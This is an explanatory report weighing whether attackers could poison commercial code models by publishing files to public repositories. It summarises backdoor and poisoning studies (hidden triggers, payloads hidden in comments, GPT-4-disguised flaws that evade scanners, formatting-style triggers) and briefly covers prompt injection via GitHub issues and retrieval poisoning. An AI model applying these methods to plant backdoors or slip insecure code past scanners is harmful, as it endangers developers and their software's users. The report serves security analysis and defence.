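# Poisoning Commercial Code Models Through Public Repositories: How Realistic the Attack Is

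## How public code reaches a commercial model, and what poisoning it means

A commercial code model is a language model that a company sells or serves for writing software without publishing its full training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer such models, as assistants that suggest code or as agents that edit a customer's files and run commands. To build one, a company gathers trillions of words of text and a great deal of source code. Some of that code comes from public repositories, which are project folders that anyone with a free account can put on a site such as GitHub. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Because anyone can publish code, an attacker could publish some for that purpose.

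People disagree about whether this attack is realistic against the models that companies sell. Publishing a file costs almost nothing, and researchers have changed models' behaviour with small numbers of planted files. But vendors clean their data and train the model further afterwards, and an attacker has easier ways to reach the same victims. Both sides mostly cite experiments on models that researchers trained or tuned themselves, because outsiders cannot search a vendor's corpus for a given file or rerun its training.

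### What vendors disclose about their code data

Vendors used to disclose more about their training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in language-model security research, includes a table of what developers have made public. OpenAI said it trained Codex, its 2021 code model, on 159 GB of code from GitHub. For GPT-4, two years later, it listed only "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources".

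Two laws now require vendors to describe their training data, and the resulting summaries confirm that vendors train on public code but don't identify which code. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), written for the European Union's AI Act, covers a code model that the company released in August 2026. It lists GitHub public repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), commit histories, notebooks and shell scripts, but does not name the repositories. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists software code, datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, and open-source software that Anthropic's crawler collected. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists source code, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

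AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, grades these documents. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, though the official template asks for them, and that most did not state which edition of Common Crawl they used. California's law has produced even less detail. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset. Goodwin says this is because vendors treat the choice and cleaning of data as trade secrets.

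Access to the finished model would not reveal what data it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 27 releases whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Only one met the paper's criterion for disclosing public datasets, and none documented its data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. This secrecy hampers attackers as well as researchers, because someone who plants a file is not told whether a vendor collected it.

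### The attacker

Throughout this report, the attacker is an outsider who can publish code but has no access to the vendor's systems. The attacker can open accounts, create repositories, fill them with files and try to make them look popular, but cannot choose what the vendor collects, see its filters, or edit the model's weights or its users' code.

In *You Autocomplete Me*, an early study of this attack on code completion, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) also distinguished data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds files to repositories, from model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model directly on the bad files. An insider or someone with stolen vendor credentials could carry out model poisoning. The difference matters when reading results because model poisoning gives the attacker far more control. They also found that a data poisoner does not need to know the model's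 exact architecture.

Outsiders can also supply training data through their conversations with a model. Microsoft used conversations from GitHub Copilot customers who had not opted out as inputs to the later training of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, so a customer could try to poison a model this way. This report does not cover that attack, which has different defences.

### One poisoned file, link by link

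Suppose someone publishes a file that encrypts a document in ECB mode, an outdated way of applying a cipher. ECB encrypts each block of text separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and patterns in the document remain visible. Schuster and colleagues used ECB as one of their payloads, the harmful outputs an attacker wants from the model. Eight things have to happen for the file to do any damage.

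The attacker must first publish a poisoned file, which is easy. The file needs correct syntax, or a simple check will discard it, but it does not need to work. Schuster and colleagues allowed their files to be functionally broken, reasoning that nobody executes training data.

The vendor must then collect the poisoned code. When Schuster and colleagues wrote, builders of code models typically picked popular repositories by their GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, and about 600 stars put a Python repository among the top 5,000. Attackers can inflate star counts with fake accounts, and online services claim to sell stars. Present-day selection rules are mostly unknown. The code must also be public before the vendor finishes collecting data. Microsoft collected some data for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as late as July 2026, though it did not state which datasets ran that late. It released the model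 on 11 August and does not keep training it in service, so a file published that September could reach only a later model.

Next, the file must get through cleaning. Microsoft and OpenAI both report removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety. Microsoft's "fuzzy" deduplication also removes nearly identical files. Neither company says what share of files it drops or mentions a check for insecure code.

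The model must learn from what remains. Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage. The model reads the corpus in small pieces called tokens, predicts each next token, and adjusts its weights to make the actual one more likely. One poisoned file pushes the weights slightly towards ECB, while every clean file that uses a safer mode in a similar place pushes them the other way.

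How many poisoned files an attack needs is one of the main points of contention. People measure the quantity either as a share of the training data, called the poison rate, or as a number of files, and the two measures can suggest opposite conclusions. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 files of 1,000 tokens each make up one token in 40 million. That share seems too small to have an effect, but 250 files seems easy for an attacker to produce. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a trade-press article, quotes Anthropic's conclusion, from a study with the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute, that the number of files determines whether an attack succeeds. Whether that holds for code, and at the size of a commercial corpus, needs a closer look at the experiments.

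Anything the model learned in pretraining must then survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. The vendor trains the model on selected examples of good answers, then sets it tasks and rewards successful attempts. These stages may suppress a habit learned in pretraining, or leave it intact if no task happens to involve it. New public code can also enter during these stages. Microsoft describes a middle stage between pretraining and post-training, and reports that the data for its middle and later stages contain a higher proportion of code, repositories, pull requests and commits than its general model received. A poisoned file that enters at these stages is followed by less training than one that enters during pretraining.

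After the model is released, a developer must ask it for code that brings out the behaviour, in this case code that encrypts data, and the developer or an agent working for them must accept the suggestion. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) warns that inexperienced or inattentive users may not recognise vulnerable code. Schuster and colleagues chose payloads with this in mind, such as ECB mode, which programmers already use by mistake. Ordinary tests offer little protection, because a program that encrypts in ECB mode still runs normally.

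Finally, someone must exploit the resulting code. This step gets less attention than the others, and it looks weak for the ECB file. The attacker does not know which programs contain the flaw, so he would have to find one and obtain its encrypted data. If the payload had been a web address he controlled, each affected program would have connected to his server.

Every link must hold. If p₁ to p₈ stand for the probability of each link, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that the whole chain holds is

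P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

If publication is certain and the other seven links each have a probability of 90 per cent, P is about 48 per cent. If they each have a probability of 50 per cent, P is below 1 per cent. Nobody has measured these values for a commercial model, and the figures only illustrate how quickly P falls in a long chain as each link becomes less likely.

The formula describes a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. He can publish hundreds of files, and he needs only enough of them to get through publication, collection and cleaning. One poisoned model may also serve millions of developers, so the attack can still produce victims even if few developers make the relevant request or accept the poisoned code. Volume can't easily make up for a low chance of success at learning or post-training, because each happens only once per model. The steps also interfere with one another.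 More copies of a file should teach the model more, but they also give deduplication more to catch, and a payload subtle enough to pass a filter may be harder for the model to learn.

### Three aims

Attackers can want quite different things from a poisoned model, and the chain is not equally strong for each.

A *hidden-trigger attack*, or backdoor, makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen cue, the trigger. For example, a model might write normal code except in files that mention a fictional library called Marigold, where it ends each function with a remark about gardening. Few clean files contain such a cue, so little other training data counteracts the poisoned files, which is one reason to think that a small number of them might be enough. Tests that leave out the cue would not reveal the behavior. Because an outsider cannot edit victims' prompts, the attacker must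 choose a cue that developers already write on their own or find another way to get it into the text the model reads.

A *planted recommendation* has no trigger. The model suggests the attacker's address, service or package to anyone who asks a relevant question. For example, it might recommend the same obscure forecasting service to every developer who wants to show a weather forecast in an app. The attacker doesn't need prompts to contain a particular cue, but his planted code competes with all the legitimate code that solves the same problem differently. There is a lot of such code for a common task and may be almost none for a niche one. The vendor or a customer can also discover the behaviour by chance, because it appears in ordinary use.

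A *degradation attack* aims to make the model's code worse in general, for instance by making it miscount the days between two dates more often. The damage is the goal, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit anything afterwards. But he has to change the model's behaviour across many tasks, which presumably takes much more poisoned material, and a broad loss of coding ability is the kind of fault a vendor's own tests are most likely to catch.

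So the attack can be realistic for one aim but not for another, and evidence about one aim does not automatically apply to the rest. This is easy to miss because sources use the same or similar terms differently. Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for any place in a program where a developer makes the choice that the attacker wants to influence. Their "targeted" attack, which works only in files from a chosen project or developer, is a hidden-trigger attack in the sense used here. Their "untargeted" attack affects everyone who has to pick an encryption mode. It is like a planted recommendation, but for an insecure setting instead of a product. ITPro uses "nontargeted" for attacks that degrade the model as a whole.

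Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. The rate depends heavily on which suggestions they count. In one of Schuster and colleagues' attacks, on a completion tool built on the language model GPT-2, the probability that ECB was the tool's top suggestion in the targeted project rose from 0 to 73 per cent. When they counted any appearance among the top five suggestions, nearly all their attacks succeeded nearly all the time. The 73 per cent comes from model poisoning, which the outsider assumed here could not carry out. Even a rate from data poisoning covers only the middle of the attack, because the experimenter puts the files into the corpus and types the request himself.

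### What does not count as poisoning the training data

Malicious text in a public repository can also harm people without entering any training set. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads while someone is using it. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers at Novee Security hid instructions in GitHub issues, the public bug reports attached to a project, and found coding tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI vulnerable to them. Flawed code can also reach a model through retrieval. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), the attacker publishes flawed code in the hope that a company will copy it into a library of examples, which a search program consults for each developer request. The model then sees the flawed example beside the request and imitates it, with its weights unchanged.

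Publishing a malicious package is simpler still, since the harmful code runs on the machine of whoever installs it and no model needs to be involved. *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* (Jacobs, 2026) reports an estimate that one criminal group has tampered with more than 500 tools and packages this way.

The word "poisoning" is used in all of these settings. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) uses "repository poisoning" for attacks on agents that work inside a malicious repository, which do not involve training. In Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), the security firm Island describes asking Gemini and ChatGPT for a free connector to the retailer Walmart. Both recommended the same malicious repository first, although nobody had given them a link. The person asking could not tell this recommendation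 from one planted through training data, but Island attributes it to the assistants searching for tools and treating the attacker's description as legitimate documentation.

Text that a model reads during use stops affecting its answers once someone deletes the text or the model no longer sees it. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so its effect can persist after GitHub removes the repository, and should still appear when the model answers with search switched off and no outside files in its context.

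## The case that the attack is cheap and practical

Researchers who consider the attack practical start with how little access it requires. A code model trains on thousands of repositories, and Schuster and colleagues pointed out that the owner of any one of them can add or change its files. An attacker who already maintains a popular project doesn't need to make a new one look popular.

Vendors also need more code than their staff could read. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, argue that builders of large models import outside data with little human oversight because creating their own would be too expensive. They cite a 2020 survey in which industry practitioners ranked data poisoning the most important threat to their machine-learning systems.

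A small number of files might be enough to poison a model. Researchers have changed what code models suggest with as few as 160 planted files, and Anthropic and its partners later reported that about 250 documents could insert a backdoor in general language models. One successful attack could also reach many people. Schuster and colleagues trained three payloads into a single model, so one poisoned model can carry several attacks.

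The last part of the argument is that victims would struggle to trace the harm. In ordinary software development, a bad line of code usually has a recorded author. A model's weights carry no such record, and Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* that this opacity makes a poisoned model harder to detect than a backdoor in code. Insecure suggestions aren't evidence of poisoning by themselves, because clean models make them too. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs GitHub Copilot wrote were vulnerable. People who hold this view can also point to a developer who reported losing cryptocurrency after ChatGPT recommended a fraudulent service for the Solana network, although nobody has shown that poisoning caused the recommendation.

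### The first attack on code completion

Schuster and colleagues provided the original experimental support for this argument by attacking code completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as a developer types. One tool used GPT-2, which has over 100 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the other used their own rebuild of Pythia, the design behind an early version of Microsoft's IntelliCode. They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories.

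They poisoned the data by adding files carrying three payloads. These were ECB mode, SSLv3 (an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections), and a weak setting for turning passwords into encryption keys. Most attacks used 800 to 2,400 planted files.

The poisoned GPT-2 tool made ECB its top suggestion in 100 per cent of tests, up from zero. The rate rose from 2 to 91 per cent for SSLv3, and from under 1 to 77 per cent for the weak password setting. Pythia was harder to poison. SSLv3 became its top suggestion in about 40 per cent of tests, but ECB never did. Neither tool became less accurate on other code, so a vendor who checked only general accuracy would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

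Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to one chosen project. For GPT-2, they used 6,000 planted files per attack. The insecure option became the top suggestion in 38 to 50 per cent of tests in the targeted project, but also in 22 to 25 per cent of tests elsewhere. When they trained the model directly on the bad files, the average effect on other projects was below 1 per cent. An outsider who could only publish files therefore had much less control over who was affected.

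### Hiding the payload

The planted files in this first attack contained the insecure code in plain view. Aghakhani and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for known security flaws, on files they had poisoned in the same way. For one payload, a single existing Semgrep rule caught every poisoned file, so a vendor could have deleted them before training.

They designed two attacks to remove this weakness. The first, Covert, put the flawed code in comments and documentation text, which scanners generally ignore, but a defender who searched the whole file for the payload could still find it. The second, TrojanPuzzle, therefore left part of the payload out of the planted files. It taught the model to copy a word from elsewhere in the developer's file into the suggestion, so that the model would assemble the flaw itself.

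For their main tests, Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open Salesforce model that had already trained on code. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller collection, in this case 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 per cent) were poisoned. The four payloads were all common web security flaws, including SQL injection, which lets a visitor slip commands into a database query, and path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder.

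The trigger was the coding situation, such as a developer writing a function that sends a file to a user, so the attacker didn't need to insert a special phrase. For each payload, the researchers gave the model 40 unfinished pieces of code and asked for ten suggestions on each. They counted a success if at least one of the ten contained the payload, and reported the best result from three randomness settings.

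By this measure, the older attack with visible payloads succeeded on 42 per cent of the prompts, Covert on 41 per cent and TrojanPuzzle on 20 per cent. Hiding the code in comments barely reduced the success rate, while leaving out part of the payload halved it. These rates are lower than those of Schuster and colleagues, even though this measure is more generous because it counts a prompt as a success if any one of ten suggestions is bad. TrojanPuzzle also works only if the developer's file contains the missing piece, which was true of 98 per cent of relevant files for one payload but only 37 per cent for SQL injection.

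One test by Aghakhani and colleagues gives the proponents considerable support. They kept 160 poisoned files but doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files. TrojanPuzzle's success rate barely moved, from 20.4 to 20.0 per cent, and Covert's fell from 41 to 35 per cent. For path traversal, they went up to 240,000 files and saw no significant change. This suggests that the number of poisoned files mattered more than their share of the fine-tuning set, at least as the set tripled in size.

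Other results were less favourable to the attacker. A larger, 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model was slightly harder to poison. Further training on the same poisoned collection also weakened the attacks. For path traversal, Covert's success rate fell from 78 per cent after two passes through the data to 50 per cent after ten. The payload that was rarest in ordinary code was the hardest to teach. It occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers collected, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload. The success rate for path traversal also somewhat overstates the effect of poisoning, since the model had suggested that flaw on 12.5 per cent of prompts before it was poisoned.

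Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, identified further weaknesses in these attacks. If a vendor strips comments before training, a payload hidden in them disappears. Even when the attack works, the model outputs the flawed code undisguised, so a scanner can catch it before it reaches a finished program.

The CodeBreaker attack used GPT-4 to rewrite flawed code so that it kept its flaw but scanners no longer recognised it. The attack placed this code in ordinary program text instead of comments. Because the model learned to suggest the disguised version, the rewriting hid the flaw from scanners both in the training data and in the model's suggestions.

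Yan and colleagues used nearly the same set-up as the earlier study, with the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, 80,000 files and 160 planted ones, of which 140 carried the payload and 20 were normal examples. In one test, the trigger was a fixed comment and the payload was cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. After one pass through the data, the model gave ten suggestions for each of 40 triggered prompts. At least one suggestion contained the flaw for 25 of the prompts, and 178 of the 400 suggestions contained it overall. Without the trigger, only one of 40 prompts produced the flaw.

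But a developer is unlikely to type the attacker's chosen comment. Yan and colleagues also tried a more natural trigger, a line that many web projects written with the Flask toolkit already contain. The attack worked on 28 of 40 prompts with this trigger, but it also produced the flaw on 16 of 40 prompts without it, so it was less well hidden than with the comment trigger.

Yan and colleagues reported that all the insecure suggestions from earlier attacks failed because scanners could detect them. That is fair if the victim scans every suggestion. For developers who don't, the older attack with a visible payload succeeded on 22 of the 40 triggered prompts, about as many as CodeBreaker. CodeBreaker's advantage therefore depends on how carefully the vendor and its customers check code.

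The disguise was also imperfect. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, still caught 38 per cent of the disguised versions of one of the 15 kinds of flaw tested. Google's Gemini Advanced recognised five of 30 disguised flaws that had fooled GPT-4. But a vendor that used GPT-4 as a stricter filter could throw away a lot of good code, because the model wrongly flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one common Python feature.

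### Using a developer's style as the trigger

The most recent of these attacks, described in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), has much higher success rates, but it relies on model poisoning, which the outsider considered here cannot carry out. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to misbehave and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a secure coding model. The victim has to download that model.

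The trigger is the way the developer formats code. Many projects use automatic formatters, programs that rearrange spacing and line breaks by fixed rules without changing what the code does. After excluding unsuitable repositories, Tran and colleagues found that 68 of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub enforced a code style on contributions. A developer who uses the attacker's chosen formatter would unknowingly supply the trigger in every file.

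Tran and colleagues present their formatting trigger as an improvement on attacks that require someone to insert a special phrase into the developer's prompt. The attacks by Schuster and colleagues and the main ones by Aghakhani and colleagues didn't require this, because they relied on choices developers already make. But a formatting trigger separates one group of developers from another whatever program they are writing, which the earlier attacks often did poorly.

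Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on more than 100,000 real scripts to recognise five formatting styles. They then trained it on between 13,638 and 32,706 examples for each type of flaw, roughly half of them poisoned. To measure success, they generated one completion per prompt and checked it for vulnerabilities with CodeQL.

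The poisoned model wrote code that failed to check the data it received, a flaw called improper input validation, in 94.9 per cent of triggered tests on artificial scripts similar to those in its training. The rate was 90.9 per cent on real scripts chosen to suit the flaw and 46.8 per cent on a general sample of real scripts. The unmodified model's rate was below 4 per cent in all three cases. SQL injection was much harder to induce, with rates of 67.2, 35.3 and 1.0 per cent on the same three kinds of test. The headline figure of 95 per cent therefore reflects the attack's best conditions more than everyday programming.

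The attack also did more damage to the model's general ability than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5 per cent on two standard coding tests. In the detailed results, the model poisoned for input validation fell from 85.4 to 80.0 per cent on one test and from 90.5 to 83.6 on the other, and the model poisoned for SQL injection fell to 73.8 on the first. A buyer comparing the poisoned model with the original might notice a loss of that size.

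The poisoned behaviour was hard to remove, however. Telling the model to avoid the flaw made almost no difference. When the researchers further trained a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts, its rate of input validation flaws stayed at about 98 per cent, and its rate of SQL injection flaws fell from 72 to 60 per cent. So a fairly large and recent code model can learn a hidden trigger and keep it through some later training. But the attacker in this experiment had full control of the training and used thousands of poisoned examples, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by publishing files.

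### Whether developers accept the code

A poisoned suggestion does no harm if developers reject it. Oh and colleagues first studied this with an online survey that drew 238 valid responses. Most respondents were students, although 83 per cent had been paid to program at some point. They used coding assistants widely and often trusted the code, especially from completion tools, but underestimated the risk of poisoning.

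The researchers then brought 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, into a laboratory and divided them into three groups. One group used a poisoned tool that generated code from a written request, as ChatGPT does, another used a poisoned completion tool, and the third had no AI tool. Each developer had three tasks, which involved encrypting data, querying a database and looking up an internet address.

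Developers using the generation tool produced vulnerable code in 70 to 100 per cent of tasks and accepted the poisoned code in 70 to 90 per cent of instances. Those using the completion tool produced vulnerable code in 30 to 80 per cent of tasks. Oh and colleagues conclude that the generation tool made developers more likely to include insecure code than either the completion tool or no tool. They suggest that generation tools encourage people to copy and paste code without reviewing it. The survey respondents had placed more trust in completion tools, which turned out to be safer.

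These percentages are rough because the study split thirty people into three groups of about ten. They also include mistakes the developers might have made without any poisoning, since programmers often get encryption and database queries wrong. The study also predates coding agents that edit whole projects. Developers who use agents may read less of the code and have fewer chances to spot a flaw, but an agent can also be set to run a security scanner before finishing, and it's hard to know which effect would matter more.

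Yan and colleagues ran a smaller study in which ten participants each used both CodeBreaker and a clean model. Nine accepted at least one of two poisoned snippets, and the tenth made small edits but left the flaws in place. Six participants had security experience, but this made no statistically significant difference. People also accepted code from the poisoned and clean models at rates that did not differ significantly. Ten people are too few to rule out a real difference, but both studies suggest that human review is a weak defence against this sort of flaw.

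### What the experiments assumed

The four attacks used different models, quantities of poison and definitions of success, so their headline rates shouldn't be compared directly.

| Attack | Model in the main tests | Where the poison went | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia, trained for the experiment | The full corpus of 2,800 repositories | 800 to 6,000 files per attack | ECB became GPT-2's top suggestion in 100% of tests |
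| TrojanPuzzle, by Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | A fine-tuning set of 80,000 files | 160 files | Payload in at least one of ten suggestions for 20% of prompts |
| CodeBreaker, by Yan and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | A fine-tuning set of 80,000 files | 160 files, 140 with the payload | Payload in at least one of ten suggestions for 25 of 40 prompts |
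| Poison with Style, by Tran and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | The attacker's own fine-tuning set | 13,638 to 32,706 examples, about half poisoned | Vulnerable code in 95% of triggered tests for one flaw |

None of these researchers poisoned a commercial model, or published files to see whether a vendor would collect them. Schuster and colleagues explored a commercial tool's interface to see how it used comments, but they poisoned only their own models. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the attack and test its disguise, but did not attack GPT-4. Oh and colleagues started with a poisoned tool already installed on the developer's computer. There is a good ethical reason for this, since releasing poisoned files could harm real users. But it means the experiments assume that vendors collected the planted files and, apart from the separate tests of scanners and other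 defences, that the files survived cleaning.

The models were also small. Schuster and colleagues trained each of theirs in less than a day on one graphics card. At the average file size in Aghakhani and colleagues' collection, 80,000 files come to about 0.8 GB, while OpenAI used 159 GB of code for Codex in 2021, roughly 200 times as much. In a collection of that size, the same 160 files would make up about 0.001 per cent of the data instead of 0.2 per cent. The smaller share doesn't matter if the attack depends only on the number of files, but a test that tripled the size of the collection can't show that the pattern holds when the collection grows 200-fold.

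The order of training also helped the attacker. Aghakhani and colleagues and Yan and colleagues poisoned the final training stage and measured the result without further training. Schuster and colleagues poisoned the main training corpus, which is closer to what an attacker could do through a public repository, but they had no post-training stage either. They later tried a defence called fine-pruning, which removes less active parts of the model and trains the rest on clean data. ECB went from being GPT-2's top suggestion in every test to being its top suggestion in none, and the model lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Fine-pruning was less effective for Aghakhani and colleagues, reducing the success of their visible-payload attack on path traversal from 80 to 55 per cent.

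The experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues are most realistic for a company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on code gathered from GitHub, which is roughly how Yan and colleagues describe their victim. Such a company might use a collection about as large as those in the experiments and do little training afterwards. A commercial vendor that adds public code late in training would share some of this exposure, but its collection would probably be larger and its later training more extensive.

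All four attacks also tried to make models suggest insecure code, so the attacker would still have to find an affected program and exploit it. Aghakhani and colleagues mention an alternative: a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's. The company would benefit whenever a developer accepted the suggestion, without having to exploit a flaw, but none of the four studies tested this kind of payload.

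## The case that the attack is a poor choice

Most sceptics accept that a model can learn a planted flaw. They doubt that a sensible attacker would choose to cause harm this way.

Critics' best-known objection is that vendors clean their data, and *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) calls poisoning "very vulnerable to data-cleansing". Another is that nobody has publicly confirmed that code planted in a repository changed a commercial model's suggestions. Critics also argue that attackers have easier methods, such as stealing a developer's ChatGPT password or getting the developer to install a malicious browser extension. Ryu and colleagues built and tested both.

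Earlier academic surveys of poisoning research raised doubts. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) argued that many experiments give the attacker more knowledge and control than a real attacker would have. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) listed "the impracticality of some threat models" among the field's open problems. But *Wild Patterns Reloaded* considered attacks that need only a small share of the training data more realistic, and the code attacks that poisoned 0.2 per cent of the files are of that kind.

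The bluntest criticism comes from discussions of Poison Fountain. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect material that will damage their models. In atomic128's Hacker News thread about it, one critic imagined the companies replying "Thanks for the free work" and using the poison to improve their filters. Xe Iaso, who offers software that blocks crawlers, compared poisoning AI to urinating in the sea, according to heise's *Like peeing in the sea*. These critics have in mind attacks that degrade a model overall, and the Hacker News users are mostly pseudonymous and cite few sources. Poison Fountain also has to advertise its material to recruit helpers, whereas someone planting a single flaw would keep quiet.

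### No feedback until the model is finished

Many attackers improve by trial and error. Someone who sends fraudulent emails can see within hours which ones work and rewrite the rest. A poisoner publishes his files and learns nothing until the vendor releases a model trained on data collected after that date. He can then query the model like any other customer. If the payload doesn't appear, he doesn't know what to change, because he can't tell whether the vendor never collected his files, deleted them, or later trained the behavior out of the model.

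Ryu and colleagues also call poisoning "inflexible", because the attacker can't alter the model's behaviour once the bad data is in. Their own attacks change the instructions saved in a victim's ChatGPT account, or alter the code that appears in the victim's browser. An attacker using either method could switch to a different flaw at any time.

Attackers also get much faster feedback from text that assistants find by searching the web than from poisoned training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a fake article in February 2026 claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship. ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claim within about 24 hours. That is too soon for OpenAI or Google to have trained a new model on the article, so the assistants almost certainly found it by searching. An attacker using this method can check the result the next day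 and edit the page.

How long a poisoner would have to wait is unclear. The wait could be short with lucky timing, since Microsoft's latest data for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash were only weeks old when the model came out. It could be much longer if a vendor reuses an old pretrained model, because a new file could then affect the product only through the later training stages. One user in the Hacker News thread claimed that OpenAI had built GPT-5.2 on the same pretrained model as the much older GPT-4o, although others questioned this. Another user replied that vendors must eventually retrain on recent data to keep up, and that poisoning becomes interesting at that point.

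The attacker can wait with little effort, since the published files need almost no attention, but he can't test a vendor's choice of repositories, its filters or its post-training in advance. These are the parts he knows least about. He can rehearse on open models, since he doesn't need to know the target's exact architecture, but a rehearsal tests only whether a model learns the payload.

The inflexibility affects the vendor too, because once a model has learned the flaw, the vendor has to retrain the model, withdraw it or filter its answers. The delay should put off criminals who want quick money more than patient attackers such as intelligence agencies. Both kinds of attacker have the problem that they can't find out why an attack failed.

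### Getting the trigger into someone's work

The success rates in these experiments apply only when the trigger is already in the prompt. Outside the laboratory, the attack can succeed only if a user's real work contains the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* criticises a related problem in the wider field, where some attacks implicitly assume exact knowledge of the test inputs.

An arbitrary phrase is the hardest kind of trigger to arrange. Anthropic gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data when an attacker includes a chosen phrase in the prompt. But an attacker who can write in a developer's prompt could put a malicious instruction there without poisoning the model. The phrase's one advantage is that it can look harmless when an instruction might set off a filter. ReversingLabs, a security company, suggested that someone using TrojanPuzzle could trick developers into supplying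 the trigger, add a separate attack on the prompt, or choose a word that developers use often.

A trigger that appears in many projects makes the attack harder to hide, as Yan and colleagues found with Flask. Such a trigger also gives more people, including the vendor's own testers, a chance to notice the bad code. A rare trigger keeps the attack hidden but reaches few victims.

Suppose a million developers use a model, and one in 10,000 of them works with the library that triggers the attack. Only 100 developers can then set it off. If the model gives the payload to half of them, and half of those leave it in a finished program, the attacker ends up with 25 flawed programs and still has to find them. These figures are invented, but they show how a rare trigger can cancel out the advantage of poisoning a widely used model.

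Whether 25 programs are too few to justify the attack depends on who wrote them. If only payment companies use the library, 25 might be enough, and the attacker would already know roughly where to look for them. So the need for a trigger weakens attacks on the general public more than attacks on a particular industry.

Coding agents may also make triggers easier to supply. An agent can read many files in a project, so a trigger in a shared template might work even if the developer never types it. None of the four experiments described earlier tested this.

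### Checking the code before anyone runs it

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, helped design TrojanPuzzle, so he isn't a sceptic about whether poisoning works. But in Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code* (2024), he said that most mature software companies have people and analysis tools review code before it goes into use. He called this "the best hope for catching vulnerabilities", and said it applies equally to honest mistakes, sabotage by a person and suggestions from a poisoned assistant.

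A company that reviews code in this way doesn't need to know that its model is poisoned, or how it happened. The attacker also can't change what the model writes, so if a scanner's maker adds a rule that recognises the planted flaw, every customer who scans can keep catching it.

Better tools may strengthen this defence. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes growing evidence that language models can find exploitable flaws in human-written code, and predicts the same for model-written code. A customer could use one vendor's model to check code from another's, and an attacker would then have to poison both models or disguise the flaw well enough that the second misses it.

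People reading code on their own do much worse. Ryu and colleagues gave 21 participants coding tasks with a ChatGPT set-up that they had secretly altered to produce flawed code. Seven of the eight participants with altered account instructions missed the flaws, as did ten of the 13 with a malicious browser extension. Most participants were graduate students with formal security training. Nobody had poisoned the model's training data, but the participants were in much the same position as users of a poisoned model, because they received flawed code from a tool they trusted. The study was small and didn't include team review or automated checks, so it provides little evidence about the process Evans described.

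Ryu and colleagues argue that an automated scanner either misses some flaws or raises many false alarms. CodeBreaker's disguised payloads are an example of flaws that scanners miss. For *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of scanner findings by hand. They found that 82 per cent of CodeQL's and 74 per cent of Semgrep's pointed to insecure code, so roughly a fifth to a quarter were false alarms.

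Neal Swaelens, who worked on language-model security at Protect AI, told Dark Reading that developers might check generated code carefully at first but stop as they came to trust it. Asking them to approve everything would lead to "dialogue fatigue", where they click through without thinking. A scanner may warn people who can't program about a flaw, but Ryu and colleagues point out that these users can't safely ask the compromised tool to fix it.

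Output checking is therefore a serious obstacle when the payload is a familiar flaw and the victim is a well-run software company. It protects hobbyists and small firms much less. It may also miss a planted recommendation, because code that sends data to an attacker's service may contain no flaw that a scanner can detect.

### Models already write insecure code

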